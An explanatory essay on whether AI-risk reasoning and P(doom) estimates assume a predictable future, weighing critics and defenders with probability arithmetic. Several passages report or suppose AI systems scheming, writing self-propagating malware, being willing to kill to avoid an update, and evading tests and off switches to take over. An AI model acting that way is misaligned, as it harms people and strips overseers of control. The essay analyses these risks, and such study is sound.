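# Does AI-risk reasoning assume a predictable future, and are its probability estimates a quasi-religious practice?

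## The two charges and the defence

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. AI researchers, executives and commentators often quote such estimates, which range from almost 0 to almost 100%. Some critics argue that warnings about AI catastrophe depend on an unstated assumption that people can foresee where the technology is going. Others argue that quoting a P(doom) is closer to religious observance than to measurement. Defenders reply that giving a probability is a careful way to admit uncertainty.

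### The argument and the objections to it

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts the routes from AI to catastrophe by cause. People may misuse AI, for instance to design a pathogen. AI systems may pursue goals their makers never intended, which researchers call misalignment. Harm may also build up as societies come to depend on AI, with most people losing power even though no single system misbehaves. Grey and Segerie call a harm catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of humanity but leaves room for recovery, and existential when humanity could never regain its full potential. Under this definition, a permanent worldwide tyranny is an existential harm, as is extinction.

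Most of the dispute over p(doom) concerns misalignment. The argument is that developers will build AI systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work and that pursue goals. Those goals will differ from what the developers wanted, because nobody knows how to specify human values exactly or train them in reliably. Precautions will fail because a system more capable than its overseers can get around tests, limits and off switches, or behave well until it no longer needs to. The argument doesn't require the system to be conscious or malicious. Engineers learned to build safer bridges by studying the ones that fell, but, as Grey and Segerie point out, nobody could learn from a mistake that ended humanity.

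All of these steps concern machines that nobody has built. Anyone who asserts them seems to claim knowledge of how capable the machines will be, what they will aim at and how well the defences will hold. Critics infer that AI-risk reasoning contains a predictability premise, the assumption that people can foresee the course of AI with near certainty. People who take the danger seriously also complain about hidden assumptions. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger*, which is meant to assume as little as possible, opens by saying that arguments for extinction risk often "assume way, way too much" and leave the assumptions unstated.

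Critics compared AI-risk reasoning to religion before the current AI boom. In The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier said that people thought the debate over dangerous AI was about technology when "it is really about religion", a way of coping with the human condition through an end-of-days story. More recent critics object to the probability estimates. The economics writer Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, writes of "the ritual exchange of P(doom) estimates" and doubts that it is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI. The journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that a figure like 10% "sounds scientific" and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. The software engineer Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, adds that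 the public takes a senior researcher's percentage as an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Even Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and gives a probability himself, has warned against thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way.

These objections are hard to combine. The first is that people claim too much knowledge of the future, but people who recite a number out of group habit may not be claiming any. A critic can make both objections only by adding that speakers present the habit as foresight, which is roughly Shendruk and Gold's complaint.

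Defenders think the critics misunderstand what a probability is for. Someone who knew whether AI would kill everybody would say either 100% or 0%. Someone who gives a number in between is admitting that they don't know, and saying how far they think the evidence leans. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% p(doom) inside a laboratory can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty" about a technology without precedent. People outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce, just before take-off, that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

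The blogger Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (2026) gives an example of a probability estimate that allows for ignorance. Alexander gives a 75% chance that by 2045 AI will be capable of 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which leaves 25% for later or never. Part of that 25% is for the possibility of being "fundamentally wrong about everything", rather than for any particular scenario.

### Where the expression came from, and what people say now

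The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a website for discussion of rationality and AI. The commenter, a sceptical programmer named Tim Tyler, wondered why people had so consistently overestimated it. Tyler meant the end of the world in general, and the exchange also mentioned the Doomsday Clock and the astronomer Martin Rees's even odds for civilisation. Explanations offered in the exchange were attention-seeking and the wish to play the hero. The same exchange contains the phrase "cult of the apocalypse", so the religious comparison is at least as old as the first known use of the term.

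For years the term was a dark in-joke among people who worried about AI. It reached the newspapers in 2023, after the release of GPT-4 and public warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 110 million views, according to Axios. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%.

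Hubinger's figure is for a specific event by a specific date. Amodei was less clear about both in September 2025, when he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Alexander's 2026 figure is 20%. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in July 2025, Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, declined to give a number because it would "imply a level of precision that is not there". He still called the risk "definitely non-zero" and asked for perhaps ten times the present effort to define and address it. In a 2026 BBC interview that Harford quotes, Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put the risk below 0.01% in 2024, while Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are close to certain of disaster if anyone builds superintelligence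 with present methods. The median answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%.

Some of this spread comes from disagreement, and some from people answering different questions. Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), lists several readings of the term: that AI kills us within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, or shortly after somebody builds human-level AI, assuming somebody does. Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs humans can no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they do not, Alexander gives a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential, such as a lasting dictatorship or a nuclear war on the way. The combined probability is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44, so a reader who counts outcomes like permanent dictatorship as doom could quote Alexander's estimate as 44%, while a stricter reader would quote 20%.

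Alexander also provides some evidence for the critics' case. Alexander puts a 40% chance on an international pause in AI development and notes that the 20% estimate should perhaps fall to 12% as a result, but leaves it unchanged. This is defensible because pauses are likelier in worlds that were going to turn out well anyway, and a pause may only postpone the danger. But in *My AI Opinions*, Alexander also admits to a possible attachment to a number "with socially useful properties", one that sounds neither too high nor too low.

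### What a probability can mean

A p(doom) estimate is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Gold is right that it cannot be a frequency, and nobody who understands the term claims it is. An insurer who puts the yearly chance of a house fire at 1 in 400 is reporting a frequency, the number of fires divided by the number of houses. *What is "p(doom)"?* explains that a p(doom) of 20% does not mean that doom has occurred in a fifth of past cases. People hold credences about single events all the time, such as whether a defendant is guilty or whether a friend's marriage will last. The critics and defenders disagree about whether a credence carries any information when it is not based on a frequency.

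The usual test of probability estimates is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of 100 events. If about 70 happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level, and if only 50 happen, the forecaster is overconfident. This test requires many forecasts with known outcomes. Harford describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock made pundits accountable by tying each prediction to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting, and observes that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of all humans. Survival would also provide little evidence about whose estimate was better. Suppose Ann gives a 10% chance of extinction this decade and Bob gives 1%. Ann therefore gives survival a probability of 0.90 and Bob gives it 0.99, so surviving the decade would favour Bob's estimate by a ratio of only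 1.1 to 1.

Some critics think the problem starts earlier than that. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where nobody can measure them. Planners now use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes, their probabilities, or the model that links actions to outcomes. Harford retells a case from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden, in which strategists at a large maker of mainframe computers carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second. Their figure may have been accurate, but they had given no serious thought to whether that power would be in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Refining the forecast would not have helped, because they had left the outcome that mattered to the company off their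 list. Hassabis refused for a similar reason: nobody knows how capable AI will become, how fast, or how easy it will be to control.

A prior is the credence a person holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. People often base it on a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new event is. A commenter on *AI might kill everyone*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the typical mammal species, which lasts about a million years. Ten years is a hundred-thousandth of that, so the chance that such a species dies out in a given decade is about 10⁻⁵. The commenter puts the chance for humans lower still, at about 10⁻⁷. The post itself reports a credence in doom of a few per cent and mentions that the philosopher David Manley once said about 30%.

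The estimates of 10⁻⁵ and 3% differ by a factor of 3,000, though neither contains an arithmetic error. The mammal figure comes from a world in which no species was building something more intelligent than itself, and the dispute is about whether that difference matters. Other reference classes also conflict. Past predictions of the end of the world have all failed, which suggests a low risk, but the Neanderthals died out soon after a more capable species arrived, which suggests a higher one.

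### Determined, knowable, confidently believed

People arguing about foresight tend to confuse three claims: that the future is determined, meaning the present state of the world already fixes what will happen; that it is knowable, meaning people could find out in advance what will happen; and that a particular person is confident about it. Any of these can be true while the other two are false.

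Today's atmosphere and the laws of physics may completely fix the weather on this date next year, yet nobody can know what it will be, because tiny measurement errors grow until they make the forecast useless. No sensible person has a firm opinion about it. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, nothing fixes when a given atom will decay, but anyone can learn that half of a gram of iodine-131 will decay in about eight days. A student who has never looked up the half-life will have no confidence about this, even though the answer is available. A gambler may feel sure that one chosen atom will decay in the next minute, though nothing has fixed this and nobody could know it.

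P(doom) expresses a degree of confidence, and giving an estimate doesn't commit the speaker to any view on whether the future is already fixed. The word "doom" can be confusing, though. A commenter on *Taboo P(doom)* notes that listeners can take the number for the probability that catastrophe is inevitable, when speakers usually mean the probability that it happens. Some people inside AI companies do talk about p(doom) fatalistically, as though their own choices had no bearing on it. But the estimates often imply that such choices affect the outcome. Alexander, for example, thinks p(doom) is 20 percentage points lower if a company has an excellent, well-resourced alignment team than if it has a mediocre team that it rushes.

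The closer someone's p(doom) is to 0% or 100%, the more they claim to know about how AI will turn out. People at 99.99% and 0.01% are equally confident, so if assuming a predictable future is a fault, LeCun shares it with the most confident pessimists. The charge applies much less to someone at 20%, and still less to the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), who says in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he is "far too uncertain" to argue for any position. He still joined the scientific advisory panel of a new AI safety institute, because the stakes are high and he does not know how worried he should be.

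Even a middle estimate, such as 20%, depends on a choice about which outcomes to count. Someone who divides the future into doom and survival may well start from a different prior than someone who divides it into extinction, tyranny, utopia and muddling through. Deep uncertainty is partly uncertainty about which outcomes belong on the list.

### Wizards and prophets

Some writers on technological progress trace the whole dispute to a disagreement about how much anyone can know. Borrowing terms from the journalist Charles Mann, they use "prophets", in a non-religious sense, for people who think the danger is great enough to justify slowing or stopping AI, and "wizards" for those who disagree.

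The prophets argue that the more intelligent party is always in control, that AI will become more intelligent than people, and that people will therefore lose control. They consider this plainly sound, almost a syllogism. In Yudkowsky's view, the case is like that of an astronomer who sights a distant asteroid, works out its path and knows that it will hit the Earth. The wizards reply that orbital mechanics is simple and well understood, and that AI is neither. They add that empires overran their neighbours with science, equipment and wealth built up over generations, while a new AI would begin with none of its own, however clever it was. They see too many unknowns to project anything with confidence. If every hypothesis with equally thin evidence deserved equal attention, there would be more scenarios than anyone could work through.

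Wizards can still favour testing and caution, since people have to act whether or not they can put odds on the result. People also disagree about whether to state odds at all. Those who follow Bayesian methods will put a probability on anything, however far it is from the evidence. Followers of the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch think it is irrational even to suggest a probability for something that no good explanation covers, and they call doing so prophecy.

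## Predicting the outcome without predicting the path

The charge of assuming a predictable future best fits the people whose estimates are closest to 100%. Eliezer Yudkowsky has put the odds that a superintelligence, an AI smarter than all of humanity, would kill everyone at 99.5%. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told Vox in *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview* that the figure is "above 95 percent". Soares also objects to the word "risk", arguing that people in a car heading for a cliff would shout at the driver to stop rather than discuss "gravity risk".

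The two figures are further apart than they look. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and 99.5% means 199 to 1. To move from the first to the second, a person needs evidence that is roughly ten times as likely in a world where superintelligence kills everyone as in one where it doesn't.

Both figures are also conditional. In *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025), Soares's "at least 95%" applies if current trends continue. Soares made a weaker claim to the political scientist Yascha Mounk, calling everybody's death "the most likely outcome" of building superintelligence. In remarks included in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, Yudkowsky describes such numbers as "pretty rough log-odds" (logarithms of the odds) and wants them to be conditional on what people do. Suppose someone puts the chance of doom at 95% if anyone builds superintelligence, and the chance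 that anyone does at 60%. Their p(doom) from this source is 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%.

### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they can foresee the course of AI. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on their book's website, they distinguish easy predictions from hard ones and class the date of superintelligence as hard. Researchers can extrapolate a steady trend, such as a model's improving ability to predict the next word of a text, but nobody knows how far the trend must go before a model could kill everyone. The book also includes a story in which an AI named Sable causes human extinction. In *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn readers not to take it as a prediction, because every added detail makes the story less likely. If a story depends on ten choices and each is 80% likely, its probability is 0.8¹⁰, or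 about 11%.

They claim only that nearly all paths lead to the same outcome. This is an endpoint prediction, a forecast of where a process will end but not of how or when it will get there. Critics who accuse them of claiming to know how AI will develop have therefore misread them, although they do claim to be nearly certain of one very important outcome that nobody has observed.

The book illustrates this kind of forecast with ice and chess. Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt after ten minutes in hot water, even though nobody can say where a given molecule will be. The molecules move at random, and vastly more of their possible arrangements are lukewarm water than include an ice cube. Similarly, a beginner at chess can't guess a top program's moves, since that would mean being able to play them, but still knows who will win. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *To what extent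 can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, extends this to a hypothetical match in which all the world's grandmasters together choose one move a day against the program AlphaZero. The post's author would bet their life savings on AlphaZero winning 100 games before the humans won one.

In chess, the Elo rating system quantifies such bets. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 700, roughly the gap between the program Stockfish and the best human, gives 0.98.

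Both forecasts work because the predicted result is broad and nearly every possible path leads to it. "Melted" covers a vast number of arrangements of molecules, and "the beginner loses" covers every way of losing. The conditions also have to stay in place. Ice survives if somebody moves the glass to a freezer, and a weaker player has a better chance if the stronger one starts without a queen. *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, a LessWrong post, tests the analogy with games in which one side gives up pieces at the start. Finally, the forecaster needs some reason to believe that the process behaves like this. Physicists have tested thermodynamics for well over a century, and the rating formula summarises a huge number of games.

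Even experts with a good theory can leave something out. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, describes Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954. The designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium in the fuel, would play no part in the reaction. Their broadest forecast, that the bomb would explode, was correct, but their error about its size mattered a great deal to the people downwind.

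### Whether a tested theory supports the forecast

A review in Lawfare says that the book's thesis depends on three questions the book doesn't settle: how hard it is to align an AI, whether a misaligned one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The last question matters because it covers everything people might do to interrupt the process.

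Yudkowsky and Soares start from how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model's outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can read the model's goals off the numbers. They argue that evolution worked in a similar way. It selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans went on to invent birth control. They expect AI systems to behave well in familiar conditions and to pursue something else once they have the power to choose. They say most goals such a system might have would leave no room for people if it pursued them hard enough.

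In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) call a related point the "Anna Karenina principle": there is one way to specify the right goals for an AI and many ways to get them wrong.

This is close to the reasoning about ice, but it has a gap. A count of possibilities gives a probability only when someone knows how to weight them. Physicists give equal weight to each molecular arrangement, and experiments have confirmed their predictions. Nobody has a comparable rule for goals, and training doesn't pick goals at random. Most ways of piling girders across a river would collapse, yet most bridges stand, because engineers choose the arrangement. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that engineers understand bridges and nobody understands the inside of an AI. That's a good reason to doubt anyone who is confident of a good outcome, but being 95% sure of a bad one requires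 some knowledge of how rarely training produces the intended goals.

The fullest criticism of this kind comes from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work and so has a commercial stake in the answer. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on parables instead of evidence. They ask for a theory with some support from AI systems that people can already study, and don't make the unreasonable demand to see a hostile superintelligence first. They would call a theory of how AI systems learn "functionally unfalsifiable" if it made predictions only about superintelligence. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee how easy it would be to make language models friendly, and have since described their own views as compatible with it.

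Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change an animal's brain only through its genes, which contain nothing the animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network, adjusts every connection directly. They think this training is more like upbringing, in which a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. This weakens the evolutionary argument, but upbringing is also an analogy, and children already share most of their nature with the people who teach them.

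In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares offer evidence from existing models, listing cases that they think their theory of "alien drives" predicts. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed and tried to write self-propagating malware. In a scenario Anthropic constructed, nine out of ten models at least acted out a willingness to kill a person to avoid an update. Chatbots have fed users' delusions, even though the same models answer, when asked, that doing so is harmful. Yudkowsky and Soares consider ordinary politeness much weaker evidence about a model's drives, because companies train models to be polite.

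Barnett and colleagues reply that the behaviour on the list is rare and looks human. Blackmail and antisemitism have plenty of human precedents, so they think the list better supports a theory of "human drives". They answer the claim that good behaviour proves little with the example of a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody believes that without specific evidence.

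A likelihood ratio helps here because it measures how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Suppose that, if the alien-drives theory is true, there was a 90% chance that researchers would find cases like these by now. If the rival theory is that AI is easy to make nice, and the chance under that theory is 20%, the ratio is 4.5 and the list is fairly strong evidence. If the rival is that AI systems pick up human habits, including the bad ones, the chance might be 80%, and the ratio drops to about 1.1. Yudkowsky and Soares compare their theory with the first rival, and Barnett and colleagues compare it with the second. As for the cookies, people trust colleagues because they have known many, and nearly all were harmless. Nobody has such experience with systems more capable than their overseers.

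Several readers on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that Barnett and colleagues had asked for the wrong kind of support. One argued that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, so its absence today is what we should expect if the theory is right. A logical argument can be sound without an experiment, but its conclusion is then no more certain than its premises, which here are claims about how trained systems behave. Another reader called alien preferences a red herring, since a single human who became superintelligent might also be dangerous to everyone else. If so, showing that AIs have human drives would be less reassuring than Barnett and colleagues suppose.

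Barnett and colleagues make a stronger case that the path to catastrophe could be interrupted. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that engineers must solve alignment while AI is still too weak to kill everyone, and that the solution must then work on the first try on an AI that is strong enough. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period between those stages. They point out that Microsoft would be hard for anyone to shut down but still couldn't conquer the world. They argue that AI systems in that middle range would make mistakes that people could observe and correct, as developers did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares respond with a story about captive dragons that will roast their captors once grown, so it hardly matters how quickly they grow up. The story assumes that nothing people learn from young dragons will help with adult ones, which is the point in dispute.

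### Chains and routes

A probability near 100% also depends on how the steps of an argument combine. If doom requires six independent steps, each needs a probability of 0.95^(1/6), or 99.1%, for the whole chain to reach 95%, and 99.92% for it to reach 99.5%. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* applies this kind of arithmetic to the book, with a 90% chance of things going wrong at each stage. Five such stages give 0.9⁵, or 59%, which is alarming but far from certain.

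Suppose there are four independent routes to doom, any one of which would be enough, and each has a 50% chance of happening. The chance that none of them happens is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, so the chance of doom is about 94%. Someone can therefore be about 94% confident of doom without being more than 50% confident in any one route.

The best-known chain is in the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which considers AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their own strategic position. The argument has six steps, and Carlsmith gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had come true.

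| Step | Probability given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people are able to build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
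| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith first published an estimate of about 5% in 2021, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. Small changes to the individual probabilities can double the result. If the first five become 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, the product rises to 10.4%, and few people could explain why 46% is a worse judgement than 40%. The number of steps is also a choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) recasts Carlsmith's premises as a slightly different set of claims, including a separate claim that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

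Soares has argued that Carlsmith's method is biased. Yudkowsky calls the general problem the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that people dislike assigning probabilities close to 100%, so each extra step lowers the answer, and that they forget to revise the probabilities of later steps on the assumption that earlier ones succeeded. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. Once his campaign had survived several stages, 50% was too low for the next, because whatever had helped it survive those stages was still helping it.

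A made-up example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and each of six steps has a 90% chance of happening in a dangerous world and a 10% chance in a safe one. At the start, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying these chances as though the steps were independent gives a 1.6% chance that all six happen. But if the first step happens, the world is probably dangerous, and the second step's chance rises to 82%. The correct probability that all six happen is 27%.

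The same dependence weakens the argument from many routes. If four routes have the same 90% and 10% chances of opening in those two worlds, each still has a 50% chance before we know which world we are in. But the chance that at least one opens is 67%, rather than the 94% it would be if the routes were independent, because in the safe world they will probably all stay closed. Real routes to catastrophe also share causes, such as whether alignment turns out to be hard.

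The real argument mixes both structures. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) lists several advantages that AI could have over people, such as speed and mathematical ability, and argues that many of them would each be enough for it to outperform humans. These are separate routes to a single step, an AI capable of winning. Whether it would want to win is another step, and Growiec and Prettner's many ways of getting the goals wrong are routes to that one. Even if every step contained four independent routes and so reached 94%, a chain of three such steps would come to only 82%. To get above 95%, Yudkowsky and Soares need either several steps to be close to certain or survival to depend on a long chain of successes.

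They do tend to see survival that way, as the word "anyone" in their title suggests. If ten developers each had a 90% chance of making a safe superintelligence, and one failure were fatal, humanity's chance of survival would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. This calculation again treats the developers as independent, although they use similar methods and read each other's research. It also assumes that no safe system could stop a dangerous one.

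In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023) suggests dividing one's probability between the two structures. Someone who gave equal weight to Carlsmith's original 5% and the four-route 94% would get about 50%, mostly from the second model. Sempere leans towards the chain and would add a step to it, because an AI that caused a large catastrophe might not go on to kill everyone. Sempere also describes social pressure to accept Soares's objection outright instead of giving it some weight.

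### Whether a superintelligence could foresee enough to win

To defeat humanity, an AI would itself seem to need to foresee what people will do. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that any intelligence faces limits on prediction, because small errors grow exponentially in chaotic systems such as the weather. Detailed weather forecasts become useless after about ten days, and a better computer can extend them only slightly, since each further day requires much better measurements.

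Pinball is a simpler case. According to AI Impacts' *You can’t predict a game of pinball*, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. Over 12 bounces it grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, so an initial uncertainty the width of an atom becomes about two centimetres, roughly the size of a disk. Nobody can launch a ball more precisely than to within an atom's width, so its path after those 12 bounces can't be predicted.

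The human brain also appears to be partly chaotic. For this reason, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) dismisses stories in which a confined AI makes one remark to a visitor, the remark changes the visitor's tone of voice with the next person, and the consequences eventually lead to factories that can kill everyone. No intelligence could plan that far through other people's reactions. If people are hard to simulate, they may also be harder to manipulate than some warnings imply.

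This argument rules out some plots, but an AI could win without them. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that humans carry out plans even though chaos limits them too. Engineers can hold a double pendulum upright by vibrating it rapidly, although its free motion is chaotic. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* observes that good pinball players keep the ball in the parts of the table where they can control it. People also forecast what weather they can and build roofs for protection. An AI that adjusted its plans as events unfolded wouldn't need to know the path in advance to win, just as Yudkowsky and Soares don't need to know it to predict the outcome.

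A superintelligence also wouldn't need to be perfect. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* argues that "dominant doesn't mean perfect". The program misjudges some positions and still beats every human. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* adds that a limit on prediction is no reason to think humans are already near it. The gap in ability between the players decides a contest, and chaos reduces that gap without necessarily closing it.

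It is unclear how much unpredictability reduces the advantage of greater intelligence. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* argues that, under great uncertainty, greater intelligence helps on average over a long time but may not decide one limited contest. A struggle for control of the world might happen only once. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman go further, arguing that detailed calculation helps most with short-term goals and that people using narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence over long-term ones. Their evidence includes Swedish data in which doctors and lawyers have higher measured cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts accepts that the advantage may be smaller than people expect, but sees no reason in this to think it is close to zero.

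The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compares AI systems with people chosen for their unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment supplies such forecasters, so it has an interest in the result. Its objection concerns who is ahead now, but the size of an AI's advantage depends on how much better than the best people any forecaster could become, and neither side's figures show that.

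## When a small probability is enough

Most people who want action on AI risk are far less sure of disaster than Yudkowsky and Soares, and their case doesn't depend on being sure. People who live near a nuclear power station want it to have safety engineers, even if the chance of a serious accident in their lifetime is below one in a thousand. In *X-risk agnosticism*, the philosopher Richard Chappell applies the same reasoning to global catastrophes, including those from AI. He leans towards a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe of some kind this century, thinks anything from 0.1% to 5% is reasonable, and calls these "basically made-up numbers".

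The wide range reflects Chappell's doubts about how to estimate the risk. Like Sempere, Chappell divides weight among several methods, and even a small weight on one that gives a high risk can bring the overall estimate to about 1%.

To decide whether a risk of that size justifies an action, people can compare the loss they expect the action to prevent with its cost. Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe, *r* the share of that probability that the action would remove, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *c* the cost of the action. The action is worth taking if

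*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

Suppose *p* is 2% and the action would remove a tenth of the risk, bringing it down to 1.8%. Then *p* × *r* is 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.002, and the action is worth taking if it costs less than 0.2% of the loss. Someone who acts on this calculation still thinks there is a 98% chance the catastrophe won't happen.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the value American policymakers place on a life, around $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk from AI falls within the next two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP every year on reducing it. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.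 In most versions of his model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if the welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

Jones adds that the 5% figure depends on how effective the spending is. The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. If the spending removed only a tenth of the risk, the value would fall to $10,000 per person, and the figure of 5% of GDP would fall to 0.5%.

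Under this rule, a large error in *p* may not change the decision. With *r* at 10% and a life valued at $10 million, a 2% risk justifies spending up to $20,000 per American. Yann LeCun put the risk below 0.01%, but even a risk of 0.01% would justify up to $100 per American, or about $34 billion for the whole country. People whose estimates differ by a factor of 200 could therefore support the same $30 billion programme, as long as they agreed that it would remove a tenth of the risk.

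### Whether an action helps

That agreement is harder to get, because *r* is a forecast too. To estimate it, people have to compare what would happen with and without the action, and they need to know the direction of the effect as well as its size. Suppose an action is as likely to raise the risk by a tenth as to lower it by a tenth. The expected value of *r* is then 0.5 × 10% − 0.5 × 10%, or zero, so the expected gain is zero at any *p* and the resources spent on the action are wasted. Someone who raises their *p* from 2% to 50% has no more reason to act than before, because the possible harm and the possible benefit grow by the same factor.

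Even moderate doubt about whether an action would lower or raise the risk greatly reduces its expected value. If the action has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by a tenth and a 40% chance of raising it by a tenth, the expected *r* is 2%. At a *p* of 2%, the action is worth 0.04% of the loss, a fifth of what it would be worth if it were sure to lower the risk by a tenth.

Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, argues that serious attempts to reduce existential risk are prone to backfire. A country that cuts its nuclear arsenal may lose the ability to retaliate and so tempt an enemy to strike first. Scientists who make pathogens more dangerous to prepare for pandemics may cause one through a laboratory leak. A safety-minded AI company that tries to stay ahead of less careful competitors may build dangerous systems before anyone knows how to align them.

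Friederich thinks such cases are typical because an action often has several fairly reliable effects that work against each other. For example, research on solar geoengineering might let governments cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, but it might also weaken their will to cut emissions. It is very hard to tell which effect would be larger.

These examples show that good intentions don't determine the sign of *r*, but not that help and harm are equally likely, which would itself be a precise claim about the future. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour before releasing it is a more direct way to lower the risk than joining a race in order to win it safely. But testing might also give people false confidence, and nobody has a record of averted AI catastrophes from which to measure whether it does more good than harm.

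### Cluelessness

Philosophers use the word "cluelessness" for not knowing whether an action's total effects will be good or bad. Hilary Greaves's 2016 paper *Cluelessness* separates a harmless form of it from a serious one. Helping an old lady across the road is an example of the harmless form. It delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom, which children they conceive, and everything those children go on to do. There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out, because even in a random walk, where each step is equally likely to go either way, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. But helping the old lady is no more likely to produce a future dictator than walking past her is. The unforeseeable effects therefore have the same expected value either way, and people can decide based on the effects they can foresee.

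Greaves calls the serious form "complex" cluelessness. It arises when people have some reasons to think an action's unforeseen effects will tend to be better than the alternative's, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes mosquito nets to prevent malaria. The nets save children's lives but also affect population size. There are serious arguments about whether a larger population would be good or bad, and this effect could outweigh the direct benefit. These arguments don't mirror each other as the stories about the old lady do, so people can't simply treat the better and worse outcomes as equally likely.

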